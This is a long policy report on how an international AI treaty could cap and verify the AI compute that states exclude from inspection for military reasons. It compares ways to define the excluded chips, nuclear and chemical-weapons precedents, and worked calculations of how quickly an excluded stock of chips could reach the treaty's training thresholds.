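# Limiting the military AI compute that a treaty leaves uninspected

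## What a military exclusion is and what a limit on it must achieve

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, a military exclusion is a provision that lets a state keep some of its AI chips out of routine inspection for military or intelligence reasons. Those chips are the state's excluded compute (computing power). An enclave is a closed site, or closed part of a site, that holds them. The declared chips that remain open to routine inspection are the inspected inventory. The treaty's other rules still apply to excluded chips. If the treaty bans training an AI model above a certain size, for example, the ban also applies inside the enclave, but other states cannot use routine inspections to check compliance there.

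The argument for allowing an exclusion is that some states would otherwise stay out of the treaty. A government that runs intelligence analysis on AI chips has obvious reasons to refuse foreign inspectors, and a treaty without the main military powers would restrain very little. The argument against an exclusion is that it would close rooms full of AI chips to inspectors, when the treaty exists to monitor such facilities.

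No AI treaty of this kind is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed public proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which is a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival.

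### Why an agreement would count chips and operations

Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over very large amounts of data. Training the most capable models, usually called frontier models, takes thousands of specialised chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons for building verification around that hardware. The computing power used in frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, so a frontier model requires a great deal of it. The hardware sits in large buildings that outsiders can notice. Governments can withhold chips, whereas code and data can be copied freely. Computing capacity can also be measured, and the supply of chips is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making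 about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft uses compute as a proxy. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed limit on operations would permit steadily more capable models. Their draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms.

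This report mostly uses two units. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps. The largest models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a treaty forbids a run or requires the state to declare it. The H100-equivalent measures computing speed. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in FP16, a 16-bit number format. Other chips count as more or less than one H100-equivalent in proportion to their speed.

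Time connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take to reach different compute totals at 50% utilisation in FP8, an 8-bit format that roughly doubles the peak speed. The chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Switching to a smaller number format does not reduce the count, because the draft counts either the FP16 equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

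### Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections

According to Wasil and colleagues, an AI agreement would have to detect training runs that break the rules and data centres that are undeclared or break the rules. They want warnings that are reliable and come before the cheating state has gained a meaningful lead.

The usual tools come from arms control, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention separates them clearly. A state first declares its relevant sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit declared sites regularly, without needing to suspect a breach. UK government guidance (2016) describes the purpose of these routine inspections as essentially checking that a site's declaration is accurate and that its activities fit the convention. Some declared industrial sites are not eligible for inspection.

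A member state can request a challenge inspection when it believes another is cheating, and the inspectors may go to any facility on the suspected state's territory, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. On paper, only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request, according to a post on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog.

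The MIRI draft borrows both tools but changes the second. Declared clusters of chips would face continuous on-site verification, which is heavier than periodic visits. A challenge inspection would need consensus in an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, so as worded, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. If the council did agree, the host state would have to grant access within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The veto matters a good deal for enclaves because an exclusion removes routine inspection and leaves the challenge inspection as the main fallback, which does little for the inspecting side if the host state can block it.

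### The thresholds in the 2025 draft

The draft's purpose is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is possible to do so safely. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence operationally, as AI with enough cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce three tiers of training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
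- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, give reviewers supervised access to the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

A stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed when the agreement began. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, many of them openly released. A treaty could not recall these models and could at most prevent large modifications to them.

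The draft also requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility and listed in a register that the state keeps up to date. The threshold is 16 because a group just under it could reach the monitored tier in about a week, but would need about two years of uninterrupted running to reach the banned one. The draft provides less intrusive checks for sites that are sensitive for national security.

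*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. The MIRI draft includes 26 of the 34 kinds of measure in the paper's tables, more than any other proposal. It is also the strictest on training. Three other proposals set a ban, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses that need further study, and they accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

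### Military use of frontier AI

Any negotiation would face the question of excluded compute from the first day, because at least one major military already runs frontier models on secret networks. The US War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that agreed to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks, in environments it labels Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. When the department announced the agreements on 1 May 2026, some of the companies had active contracts and others had yet to sign formal ones, according to an official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

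By September the department was using the models and changing suppliers. It had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported a senior official's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors. The press release is promotional, and another official told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey," so the department may use the models less extensively than the release suggests.

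Most of this appears to be inference, the running of finished models, while the MIRI draft's thresholds concern training. But chips that answer an analyst's queries can also train a model if the connections between them are fast enough. Vincent also describes government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, and under the MIRI draft, any process that does so is a training run. A military that tuned its models inside an enclave would therefore be doing regulated training where inspectors do not routinely go.

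### Two tests for a limit

A limit on excluded compute must prevent a state from using that compute to defeat the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. A military exclusion deliberately breaks this principle. The drafter can compensate by keeping the excluded capacity too small for a violation, by putting it under some check other than routine inspection, or by doing both.

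*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) would exempt a data centre from further monitoring if an on-site inspection confirmed that its chips were too few, or of the wrong type, for a large training run. A military exclusion, by contrast, exempts a site because it is secret, and its chips may be capable of a large run. Small sites are not automatically safe either, because progress in distributed training may let a developer combine several of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for inspectors searching for undeclared clusters.

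A state could abuse an enclave by running a forbidden training job on the chips it had openly excluded, or by bringing in newly made chips without reporting them. It could also store chips there that it had never declared, since inspectors can't enter the site. A limit must reveal such a breach quickly, and a year's delay would be too long, because the state could move from compliance to a forbidden capability before other states can respond, which arms controllers call breakout.

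The other test is whether checking the limit exposes secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the problem a "transparency-security tradeoff" and finds it most acute where basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal strategically sensitive information. Yet location and capacity are the first things an inspecting side would ask for. Wasil and colleagues expect a state's tolerance for intrusive checks to vary with international tension and with how seriously it takes the risks of advanced AI.

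Each test is easy to pass on its own. Foreign engineers with full access to every machine would be able to determine whether the state was training a forbidden model, but no intelligence agency would admit them. If the state only made a promise about its enclaves, it would reveal nothing about them, but it wouldn't prove that it was complying.

### A running example

Suppose a treaty lets a state exclude a total of 5,000 H100-equivalents from inspection, and the state holds them at two enclaves. The treaty's training threshold is either 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, or 10^26 FLOP, which falls between the published bans at 10^25 and 10^27. No government has proposed these terms.

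The excluded stock is more than 300 times the cluster size that the MIRI draft would leave undeclared, and it would cost roughly $156 million at that draft's 2025 prices. But it is a small share of the world's frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million. If each of those chips counts as one H100, the stock equals about one in 4,000 of them.

The two enclaves would also be small enough to be hard to detect by satellite. Together they would draw about 5 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite imagery reliably identifies data centres above 10 megawatts. In the one open study behind that figure, an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may well do better, but the inspecting side could not count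 on finding these enclaves by satellite if the host state did not disclose them.

At the same speed and utilisation, the 5,000 chips need a hundred times as long to perform 10^26 operations as to perform 10^24. A stock that would be alarming under a treaty with a 10^24 threshold might therefore be tolerable under one with a 10^26 threshold.

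## Deciding which computing may be excluded

A treaty that limits excluded compute has to define which chips qualify for exclusion. Drafters can define them by owner (chips belonging to the armed forces), by purpose (chips used for national security work), by site (chips at listed addresses) or by quantity (any chips the state chooses, up to a fixed total).

The choice of rule matters when a state buys more chips. Suppose the state in the running example holds its full allowance of 5,000 H100-equivalents at its two enclaves, and its defence ministry buys another 2,000 to analyse satellite images. Under an owner rule, the new chips leave routine inspection once the ministry holds title to them. Under a purpose rule, they leave when the ministry declares what they are for. Under a site rule, they leave when the ministry installs them at a listed address. Only a quantity rule keeps them under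 routine inspection, and even then the ministry can exclude them by opening 2,000 other chips to inspectors in exchange.

### Chips that belong to the armed forces

If a treaty excludes computers that the armed forces own, the inspecting side can compare contracts, invoices and asset registers without entering a secret room. But the host state decides which bodies count as its armed forces, and it can exclude more computers by signing them over to those bodies.

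The rule also fits badly with how militaries obtain AI. Several of the companies that have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks are cloud providers, and inspectors could still examine chips that a ministry rents from a company. A military that rents chips would ask for the exclusion to cover any chips "owned or controlled" by the military, and a rental contract would then be enough to keep inspectors out of a room. The rule would also exclude a military hospital's chips from inspection, though they hold no defence secrets, and might not exclude those of a civilian intelligence agency.

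### Chips that do national security work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In 1998 the United States signed an Additional Protocol with the agency, a treaty that expands what the country declares and where inspectors may go. Article 1.b contains a national security exclusion with no quantity limit. According to the State Department's analysis for the Senate, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States may decline to apply the protocol where it would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to associated locations or information. The country has "sole discretion" over when this applies, and within the government the affected department decides alone.

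The decision about a private company's site can begin with one Pentagon programme manager. Under a US defence procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, a contractor notifies this manager if it has to report activities under the protocol. The manager then either assesses whether and how inspectors could have access, or sends a treaty office a written justification for keeping them out.

American law defines the exclusion broadly. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* excludes sites by both owner and purpose, covering any "current or former" Defense or Energy Department site that has direct national security significance. A site can therefore stay closed after the department has left. Congress also recorded in a finding in the U.S. Code that the country will make no declaration about such sites, so the IAEA cannot calculate how much is excluded.

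The exclusion also covers environmental sampling, in which inspectors look for traces of nuclear activity in air, soil or water. Under the U.S. Code, wide-area sampling requires the President to find, among other things, that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. Similarly, if an AI treaty's exclusion covered any measurement that might reveal something about an enclave, the host state could refuse power meters and heat sensors outside it.

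Other countries could tolerate such an open-ended clause because the protocol was never meant to restrain American weapons. According to the State Department's analysis, the protocol contains no arms control undertakings, and the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, had no duty to accept inspections. The United States volunteered so that countries without nuclear weapons would not think that inspections put their industries at a disadvantage, and the original offer was critical to winning over Germany and Japan. But an AI treaty that limits training would still apply to the chips excluded from inspection. If it copied Article 1.b, each state would decide alone how much of its computing other states could not check.

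The EU AI Act of 2024 has a narrower purpose test. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved, so a contractor's system can qualify. A system that also has a civilian use stays under the Act. Article 2(3) has no quantity limit either, although another part of the Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may carry systemic risk.

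Requiring that excluded computing be used "exclusively" for military work would be useful in a treaty, because a state would lose the exclusion by mixing in commercial work. But the requirement is hard to apply to chips. To confirm it, inspectors would have to know every job a server ran, which is the information the exclusion exists to protect. When the exclusion depends on purpose, the amount of excluded computing can also grow without anyone buying or moving a chip, since the host state only has to describe more of its work as national security.

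### Chips at listed sites

Under the 1977 safeguards agreement that the Additional Protocol supplements, the United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate".

That list names the open sites, so every site missing from it is closed, including any that the agency has never heard of. For AI chips, it would work better to list the enclaves and open every other site to inspection. If inspectors then found a large undeclared cluster outside the enclaves, it would be a breach whatever the chips were for. Harack, Trager and colleagues make the general point in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that declarations simplify an inspector's task, because any discrepancy with them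 is evidence of cheating.

Outsiders can also check some features of a site, such as its location, fence and power supply. The category can still grow if the state adds sites to the list or puts more chips into listed sites. Harack and colleagues address the adding of sites with "initial exemptions". A state could ask to shield a small number of sites or AI workloads from some kinds of scrutiny. The agreement would limit how many, and the limits could tighten over time. They add that other states could learn from the number and size of the exemptions, for example about the share of computing that goes to military AI.

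Limiting the size of each site would not solve the second problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how developers could spread one training run over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, using 100,000 chips in total. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a state determined to cheat could afford it. A treaty that allowed 5,000 chips per enclave without limiting the total would therefore permit a very large training run.

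Some states will object that the list itself is secret. Harack and colleagues suggest cryptographic escrow, which lets a state commit to a list before showing it. The state writes down the location and contents of each enclave, uses a hash function to turn each entry into a short code, and gives the codes to the inspecting side. Nobody can work backwards from a code to the entry, but if the state later reveals an entry, inspectors can recompute the code and confirm that the entry has not changed. The method cannot show that the entry was true when the state wrote it, since a false address also produces a valid code. Harack and colleagues therefore want the state to reveal some entries, ideally ones picked at random or by its adversary, because a lie could otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

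### Any chips, up to a fixed total

A quantity rule leaves the host state with the least discretion. The treaty sets the total amount of computing that may be excluded, and the state decides only which chips to count towards it. The excluded category can grow only if the parties amend the treaty or if the unit of measurement fails to capture some computing.

Scher and colleagues already use quantity to set their monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. They found no bright line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the threshold applies to any cluster that someone could configure for AI, whoever owns it and whatever it does. Their unit rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For an H100:

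989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 15,824 TPP (in trillions)

The draft also sets a memory threshold. A cluster is covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. This is meant to stop developers from using such clusters for illicit distributed training. The 5,000 H100-equivalents in the running example come to about 79 million TPP and 400,000 gigabytes of memory. If the treaty capped only TPP, the state could fill its enclaves with slower chips that had far more memory.

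A fixed total also allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after two years 5,000 chips could do what 45,000 could do at the start.

Chips inside a closed building are difficult to count, and inspectors cannot tell from a number alone which areas they may not enter. The most workable definition therefore combines a limit on total excluded compute with a list of excluded sites, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines tonnage limits with declared facilities. Purpose could remain a condition for listing a site, but it should not define what is excluded, because the host state could then change the exclusion whenever it liked.

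### Different checks instead of an exclusion

The MIRI draft contains no exclusions. Under Article VII(5), the treaty's technical body would set its checks on each cluster according to how likely the cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. Scher and colleagues recognise that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI. They would still require proof that these sites were not doing dangerous AI work.

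On paper, Article VII(3) is much stricter than an exclusion. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a set of chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment must confirm that they stay off. The paragraph makes no exception for sensitive sites, so a military that revealed too little could lose the use of its chips. But the United States and China could each block such a decision, because the draft gives each a veto over the technical body.

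The lighter checks also depend on technology that is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect that chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, and they estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state will take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would require chips to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off. Armed forces would find both hard to accept at their most secret sites.

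Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They want a system in which a military proves that it follows the rules and reveals nothing else, not even where its chips are. Such a system would greatly weaken the case for an exclusion, which is a good reason to give any exclusion an end date or a shrinking cap from the outset.

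Scher and colleagues warn that their own article, with its different checks for different sites, could make the agreement less viable if it is "viewed as unfair". It might be, because a country with no secret data centres would have inspectors at all its clusters, while the United States and China, which control the treaty's council, could claim lighter treatment for many of theirs. The nuclear system still has a similar inequality. The United States may restrict inspectors' access to protect national security activities, but according to the State Department's analysis, countries without nuclear weapons do not have that right.

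The same complaint applies to an exclusion, perhaps more strongly, because an exclusion removes routine inspection completely. But a declared cap gives other governments a figure to compare, and they could negotiate for an equal one. Confidential monitoring arrangements would be harder to compare.

### Buildings and clouds with mixed uses

Classified and commercial chips may share a building. Suppose a company's data centre holds 6,000 H100-equivalents. An intelligence agency uses 2,000 of them in a separate hall, and ordinary customers use the other 4,000. If the treaty lists the whole building as an enclave, all 6,000 count as excluded compute. The state then exceeds its cap of 5,000 even if it has no other enclave, and the commercial chips go uninspected although they do no classified work.

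Listing only the hall is more precise, but the MIRI draft treats chips in the same building as one cluster, so a drafter would need a narrower definition of a cluster. The hall would also need its own entrance, so that inspectors could reach the other 4,000 chips without passing secret equipment, and its own power meter, because a single meter for the building would record only the combined load of both halls.

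The network cables between the halls matter as much as the doors, because a fast connection would let the 2,000 closed chips and the 4,000 open ones work on a single training run while inspectors could see only two-thirds of the hardware. The treaty could limit the bandwidth between the halls. The MIRI draft treats separate machines as networked once the total bandwidth between them exceeds 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres, and a drafter could start from that figure.

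American nuclear practice allows part of a site to be excluded. According to the State Department's analysis, the United States keeps some undeclared activities at locations that belong to its civil nuclear programme. This approach works badly for computing because a job can move between two connected halls over the network, whereas nuclear material has to be physically carried.

Renting from a cloud provider causes a different problem, because the military's work could run on any of the provider's machines. Suppose a defence ministry rents 1,000 H100-equivalents at a commercial site with 50,000. An owner rule would leave the rented chips open to inspection. Under a purpose rule, each chip would leave the inspected inventory when a military job began and return when it ended. This would create gaps in the site's activity records, and the provider could attribute any gap to secret military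 work.

A fixed block of chips would be easier to check. The provider would reserve 1,000 H100-equivalents in a separate room, and all of them would count against the cap throughout the contract, even when idle. But the ministry would lose some of the benefits of renting, such as paying only for what it uses and expanding quickly in a crisis.

The other option is to keep the rented chips in the inspected inventory and protect the customer's data. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could let inspectors check inference only after a set delay, which might protect a military operation under way. The delay would also give a cheating state that much time before anyone noticed, so it suits work with little risk of breakout better than it suits training.

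### Keeping AI chips away from military sites

Some of these conflicts arise only because of where a state puts its chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart advise against building AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because inspectors checking the chips might learn other secrets. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, whose power use can hide what the AI chips are doing. They rate both measures as highly feasible within one to two years.

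In an appendix on good practice, Harack and colleagues explain that an inspector may learn a great deal from walking past an advanced weapon but little from walking past a rack of AI chips. They advise states to separate the two before any treaty exists, because a state that waits may later have to move its chips in a hurry or give up an otherwise workable inspection plan. They accept that keeping some chips near weapons may be unavoidable. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from arms control. The 1991 START I treaty barred states from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities, where they would have been harder to monitor.

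If an enclave is kept apart from weapons and other sensitive equipment, inspectors can approach the fence, examine the power supply and watch deliveries without being exposed to other secrets. This separation doesn't protect the classified data on the chips themselves. A treaty could let a state list an enclave for exclusion only if it met this condition.

The armed forces would have to give a separate enclave its own guards, cleared staff, backup power and secure communications, all of which a military base already has. Analysts on the base would depend on a long-distance connection that an enemy could cut or try to intercept. Planners could allow for these problems when designing new data centres, but moving an existing classified system would interrupt its work, so the one-to-two-year estimate looks more realistic for new sites than for existing ones.

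Arrangements that make inspection easier would also help an enemy find and attack a defence ministry's computers in a war. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer, declared places partly because other countries could more easily watch them and, if a state broke the treaty, disable them. They also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

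Some military chips cannot move to a separate site because they have to travel with a ship, aircraft or field headquarters. The MIRI draft's monitoring threshold would exempt many of these, provided nobody connects the chips into a larger cluster, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring or uses them for forbidden training.

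## Calculating how much excluded compute could break the treaty

A cap on excluded compute limits how fast a state can train a model inside its enclaves. It does not limit how large the training run can eventually become, because even a few chips will reach any total of operations if they run for long enough. To choose a cap, a drafter has to know how long a given number of chips would need to reach the treaty's training threshold. Rearranging the earlier formula for FLOP gives the answer:

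seconds to threshold = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues assume FP8 at 50% utilisation, at which 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. With those settings the formula reproduces their time to 10^22 FLOP:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Scher and colleagues describe these settings as realistic but optimistic. A run would take twice as long in FP16 at the same utilisation, or in FP8 at only 25% utilisation. The optimistic figures are still the right ones for planning, because a state that intended to cheat could first spend months improving its software on permitted work.

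### Times for different sizes of stock

The same assumptions give these times for larger stocks, if every chip works on one run without a break:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 3.2 years |
| 5,000 | 2.3 days | 234 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |

10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, and 10^26 takes about 1.17 million. For other sizes, dividing these figures by the number of chips gives the time in days.

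If the threshold is 10^24, the 5,000 chips in the running example could reach it in 2.3 days, so a run that breaks the treaty could start on a Friday evening and finish before work on Monday. Even if the MIRI draft's Executive Council approved a challenge inspection the moment the run began, the host state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and by then the run could be more than 40% complete.

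If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, the cap would have to be as low as 32 H100-equivalents, or four servers of eight chips each, for a forbidden run to take a full year. An intelligence agency could make some use of four servers, but it could not run a national analysis system on them. At this threshold, any cap high enough to be militarily useful would be too high to be safe on its own, and the other parties would also need some check on what the chips are doing.

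The same stock would need 234 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a cap of about 3,200 chips would extend that to a year. The real time would probably be longer, because a state that put all its excluded chips on one run would have to stop the military work that justified the exclusion. If it diverted only half of them, the run would take 468 days. Other governments would have months to notice a change and respond.

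But the inspecting side would have to be looking, because the 5,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, and a state that nobody checked would pass the higher threshold well before its first year was over. A cap of this size delays a violation, and the delay is only as useful as the checks the inspecting side can carry out in the meantime.

The risk from a cap depends on the absolute number of chips it allows, not on their share of the world's chips, which is tiny in the running example. Scher and colleagues make this point about chips that escape monitoring. It also applies here, because the time the excluded chips need to reach a threshold does not change when other countries buy more chips.

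### How the thresholds compare with recent models

Developers had passed the lower threshold well before the MIRI draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24. Under the table's assumptions, the 5,000 chips could match those totals in 7, 9 and 12 days respectively. All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters.

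The 10^26 threshold is near where the frontier stood in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed the threshold. Extrapolating the trend, it expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the projection is roughly right, a treaty that banned training above 10^26 in 2027 would forbid what developers had already done dozens of times.

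Frontier developers use much larger stocks of chips than the one in the running example. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Still, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and a 234-day run on 5,000 chips fits that definition.

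There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026 to compare with these thresholds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five large developers use. Calculating the size of a training run from capacity requires knowing how many of the chips worked on it and for how long.

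Extrapolation is a poor substitute because growth has not been steady. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in notable frontier runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Starting from 10^26 in February 2025, that rate would put the largest runs of autumn 2026 at around 10^27. But while OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT, it trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* treats this as an exception and argues that growth could resume.

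The size of a training run is also only a rough guide to the model's quality. The AI news publication Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A state could use a large excluded stock badly, but drafters have to plan for a state that gets more from a small stock than the FLOP count suggests.

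### Better algorithms shorten the time

Better algorithms do not make chips perform 10^26 operations any faster, so the table above stays correct. But the parties would have chosen that threshold because of what a model trained with that much compute could do, and each year algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to produce the same ability.

The MIRI draft's figure of a threefold yearly reduction comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The figure is for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Two estimates from late 2025 are higher.

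Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They combined scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here C is the model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from adding compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

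The result depends heavily on k. The reduction is fourfold if the researchers use only the LLaMA 2 models and about twentyfold if they use only LLaMA 3.1. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The other estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is higher still, with a reduction of between 16 and 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or problem-solver. It also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to reach a level of ability that already exists, which is much what a secret programme would try to do. The figure may be too high, though, since newer models can score well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests.

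The next table shows how long the 5,000 chips would take to train a model as capable as one that required 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Original run | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 days | 19 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 times | 10^26 FLOP | 234 days | 78 days | 26 days |
| 6 times | 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 days | 9 hours | 1.6 hours |
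| 6 times | 10^26 FLOP | 234 days | 39 days | 6.5 days |

At 16 times a year, the low end of MIRI's range, the 234 days shrink to 15 days after one year and 22 hours after two. Even the lowest of these rates cuts them to less than a month within two years. To keep the time at 234 days, the parties would have to cut the cap from 5,000 to about 560 over those two years if the rate is threefold, or to about 140 if it is sixfold.

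Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the 234 days to about 33, perhaps before the parties could agree on a lower cap.

An enclave may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two innovations account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains from both depend on scale, so a developer with little compute benefits less from them. If so, much of the measured progress happened because training runs kept growing, and a treaty that stopped that growth would also slow the progress. That would reassure the parties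 more about an enclave of 100 chips than one of 5,000, because 5,000 chips can reach the scale of a 2025 frontier run within a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, limits on research would have to cover work on data as well as on algorithms. The MIRI draft counts the selection and generation of training data among the methods used to create frontier models, but a finished dataset, unlike a building full of chips, is easy to carry into an enclave. The Epoch article also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of progress by close to a factor of ten, so a drafter should not base a fixed schedule of cuts on any single estimate.

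Research restrictions would be hard to check in a military setting anyway. Barnett points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research programmes. But he adds that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so other governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared into secret work.

Larger developers benefit from new methods too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a "performance effect", in which the developers with the most compute tend to keep the most capable models as long as everyone has the same algorithms. If a treaty only required states to declare runs above 10^26, open developers would probably stay well ahead of any enclave. Under a ban, open developers would stop advancing, and a cheating enclave could overtake them.

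*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states probably cannot maintain a fixed limit on compute or capability indefinitely. It argues that verification should give governments time to understand new capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. A cap on excluded compute also works only for a limited time, unless the parties keep lowering it or slow AI progress.

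### Splitting a run between enclaves or allies

The calculations so far treat the 5,000 chips as one machine, but the chips are split between two enclaves. A state could join them by distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites regularly combine their copies. Newer methods combine the copies less often, so the connection between the sites can be slower. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres.

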